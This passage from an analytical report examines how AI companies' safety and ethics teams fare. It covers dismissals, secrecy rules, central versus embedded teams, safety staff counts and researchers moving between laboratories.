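Ethics workers in the interview studies describe the same dependence on a smaller scale. Several people told Rakova et al. that coworkers listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. Morgan, a former engineer whom Ali et al. interviewed, said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team when it was delaying someone's launch.

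OpenAI's Preparedness tests, by contrast, continued even though the work had several heads in two years. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra under rules that an earlier head's team had helped to apply. Written thresholds can evidently survive a change of leader better than an informal understanding about compute, though executives can still rewrite the thresholds.

### Secrecy and conduct rules

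In six of the seven dismissals, the stated or reported reason was how the person had handled information. The exception was Gebru, whose offence was an email to colleagues. Microsoft and Meta did not accuse the teams they closed of misconduct.

If a company dismissed someone only for breaking its rules, it would have dismissed any other employee who did the same thing. Outsiders don't have the records to check whether it would have. The Indian Express quotes Wang as saying that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". She may have had Aschenbrenner in mind. But two incidents more than two years apart are equally consistent with a company that is strict about secrets and whose safety staff often handle them.

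In a post quoted by KJZZ, Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking. If that wording is accurate, OpenAI allowed him to speak to these organizations but objected to how much he did so, and an employee cannot easily tell where such a limit lies.

The fired researchers also appealed to unwritten custom in their defence, but custom protects employees only while their managers accept it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time".

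OpenAI's written rules offer little more. The Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, within limits, and refers them to a policy for raising concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework at 25% on whether the company encourages people to speak up, because the framework guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. An engineer could therefore learn through permitted channels that a model had done badly on its tests, but have no written assurance about what would happen if she objected.

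Gebru and, by his own account, Aschenbrenner were in dispute with managers before their employers accused them of misconduct. Conduct rules probably explain when and how the two left better than they explain the conflict. The 2026 firings are harder to classify because they followed a commercially important leak.

### Central teams and embedded staff

Four of the companies' explanations in the table describe moving specialists closer to the people who build the product. There are good arguments both for this and for keeping a separate team.

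A separate team can defend a finding that nobody else in the company wants to hear. The engineers responsible for Twitter's timeline would probably not have chosen to publish the ethics team's study of its political effects. A central team can also take on problems that fall between product groups, as misinformation did at Facebook.

Embedded staff hear about a design while it is still easy to change. Gabriel, a philosopher by training who did ethics work at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that most of the anger at his suggestions came from how late they arrived, and he wondered why projects reached the ethics review so near the end. Central teams can also struggle to spread their procedures, as the governance team in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* did. Engineers tend to see rules from a central office as somebody else's paperwork, whereas a colleague on the project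 knows which part of the model a rule applies to.

An embedded specialist risks adopting the product group's measure of success. People in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they had to express their work as clicks, new users or lost customers. If a specialist's promotion depends on those numbers, she has a reason to drop an inconvenient finding, even if her manager never asks her to.

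None of the cases cleanly compares central teams with embedded ones. Meta's Responsible AI team was central, but it may have been weak because its test was optional. Microsoft closed a central team but kept a central rules office and later made reviews compulsory, so it is impossible to say how much of any improvement came from embedding. At OpenAI, a separate Preparedness team did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

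Deng and colleagues conclude that ethics work lasts longer when companies build it into product reviews and pre-launch checks. They add that somebody must own the result, with dedicated staff, a way to escalate disputes and explicit authority over decisions. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft had organised its own ethics work much as the first condition recommends, but most of the companies here did not meet the second. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also wanted both conditions met, naming internal review boards alongside specialists in product groups.

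In medicine, some embedded specialists are harder to overrule. *Building and Governing AI Systems* describes the rules of NHS England, which runs the public health service there. They require both the company that makes health software and the hospital that uses it to name a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, and is accountable for the system's safety documents. She may be an employee, but her professional standing comes from outside the organisation, which cannot abolish her post to save money.

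A company's enthusiasm for embedding safety work across its teams is weak evidence of its intentions. When OpenAI ended its superalignment team in 2024, it said it was integrating the team more deeply into its research. Anthropic, which had closed no comparable team, similarly told the newspaper Mint that safety was "not siloed into one function".

### Counting the people

Anthropic was responding to an outside estimate of safety staff numbers, reported in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai, a London firm that searches public sources for business information, estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%, worked full-time on making AI safe. Of those 373, 119 were at Anthropic.

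Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including people with vague job titles and fellows on temporary contracts, but would have missed anyone who does not describe the work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, but none supplied its own figures. The estimate covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether any of the four companies was adding or losing safety staff.

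Only two of the companies in this comparison have staff counts from more than one date. Microsoft, which has a reputation to protect, reported that its full-time responsible-AI staff grew by more than half within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in protest, estimated that the company's AGI safety staff had nearly halved by August 2024. Both sources may be biased, and the counts cover different kinds of work, so they are not directly comparable.

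The AI safety field as a whole has grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an online post, estimates that the equivalent of 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025, and that the figure for non-technical safety work rose from 100 to 500. The author added up estimated staff at each known organisation, so the totals don't show how any one company treats its own team. For example, they stay the same when a researcher leaves OpenAI for a nonprofit.

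### Teams that stayed out of the news

The table contains only teams and people that companies closed, split or dismissed, because newspapers rarely report that a safety team still exists. Four of its nine rows are about OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI treats its safety staff worse than its rivals do. But reporters also watch it more closely than any other AI company, and it has made unusually specific promises that outsiders can compare with its conduct.

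Staff have also sorted themselves between companies. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts how senior researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety left to found Anthropic between December 2020 and February 2021, and how Leike later joined them. It describes a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers moving to Anthropic. In Hirschman's terms, exit to a rival removed some of the people most likely to use their voice at OpenAI. It also supplied Anthropic with employees who were more likely to agree with their leaders. A small number of public conflicts at Anthropic would therefore be poor evidence that its advocates have more leverage.

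Anthropic has still had conflicts. Its head of safeguards research, Mrinank Sharma, left in February 2026, months before Jacob Coxon resigned. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Sharma found it hard to ensure that principles really guided the organisation's actions. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic works much harder at its safety culture than other laboratories and that its staff show more responsibility, but he still considers the company's grasp of the danger badly inadequate. He follows the subject closely, but his impression comes from conversations, and no staff survey exists to compare it with.

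The best evidence against a gloomy reading of the table would be a safety team stopping a release that company leaders wanted, but no well-documented example is public. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, though the company has not said whether its leaders disagreed about it. Neither companies nor the teams that win such disputes have much reason to publicise them, since the teams usually want to keep working with the people who opposed them.

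Comparing teams within a single company removes some of these problems, since the teams share the same culture and finances. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team while expanding the office that writes its AI rules. Meta handed most risk reviews to software but left decisions about European users with its headquarters in Ireland. In each company, the function that survived had the backing of a formal policy or a law, while the one that shrank relied on goodwill or on a requirement that the company thought it could meet more cheaply. These are only two comparisons, though, and Microsoft might have kept its rules office simply because its customers ask for one.
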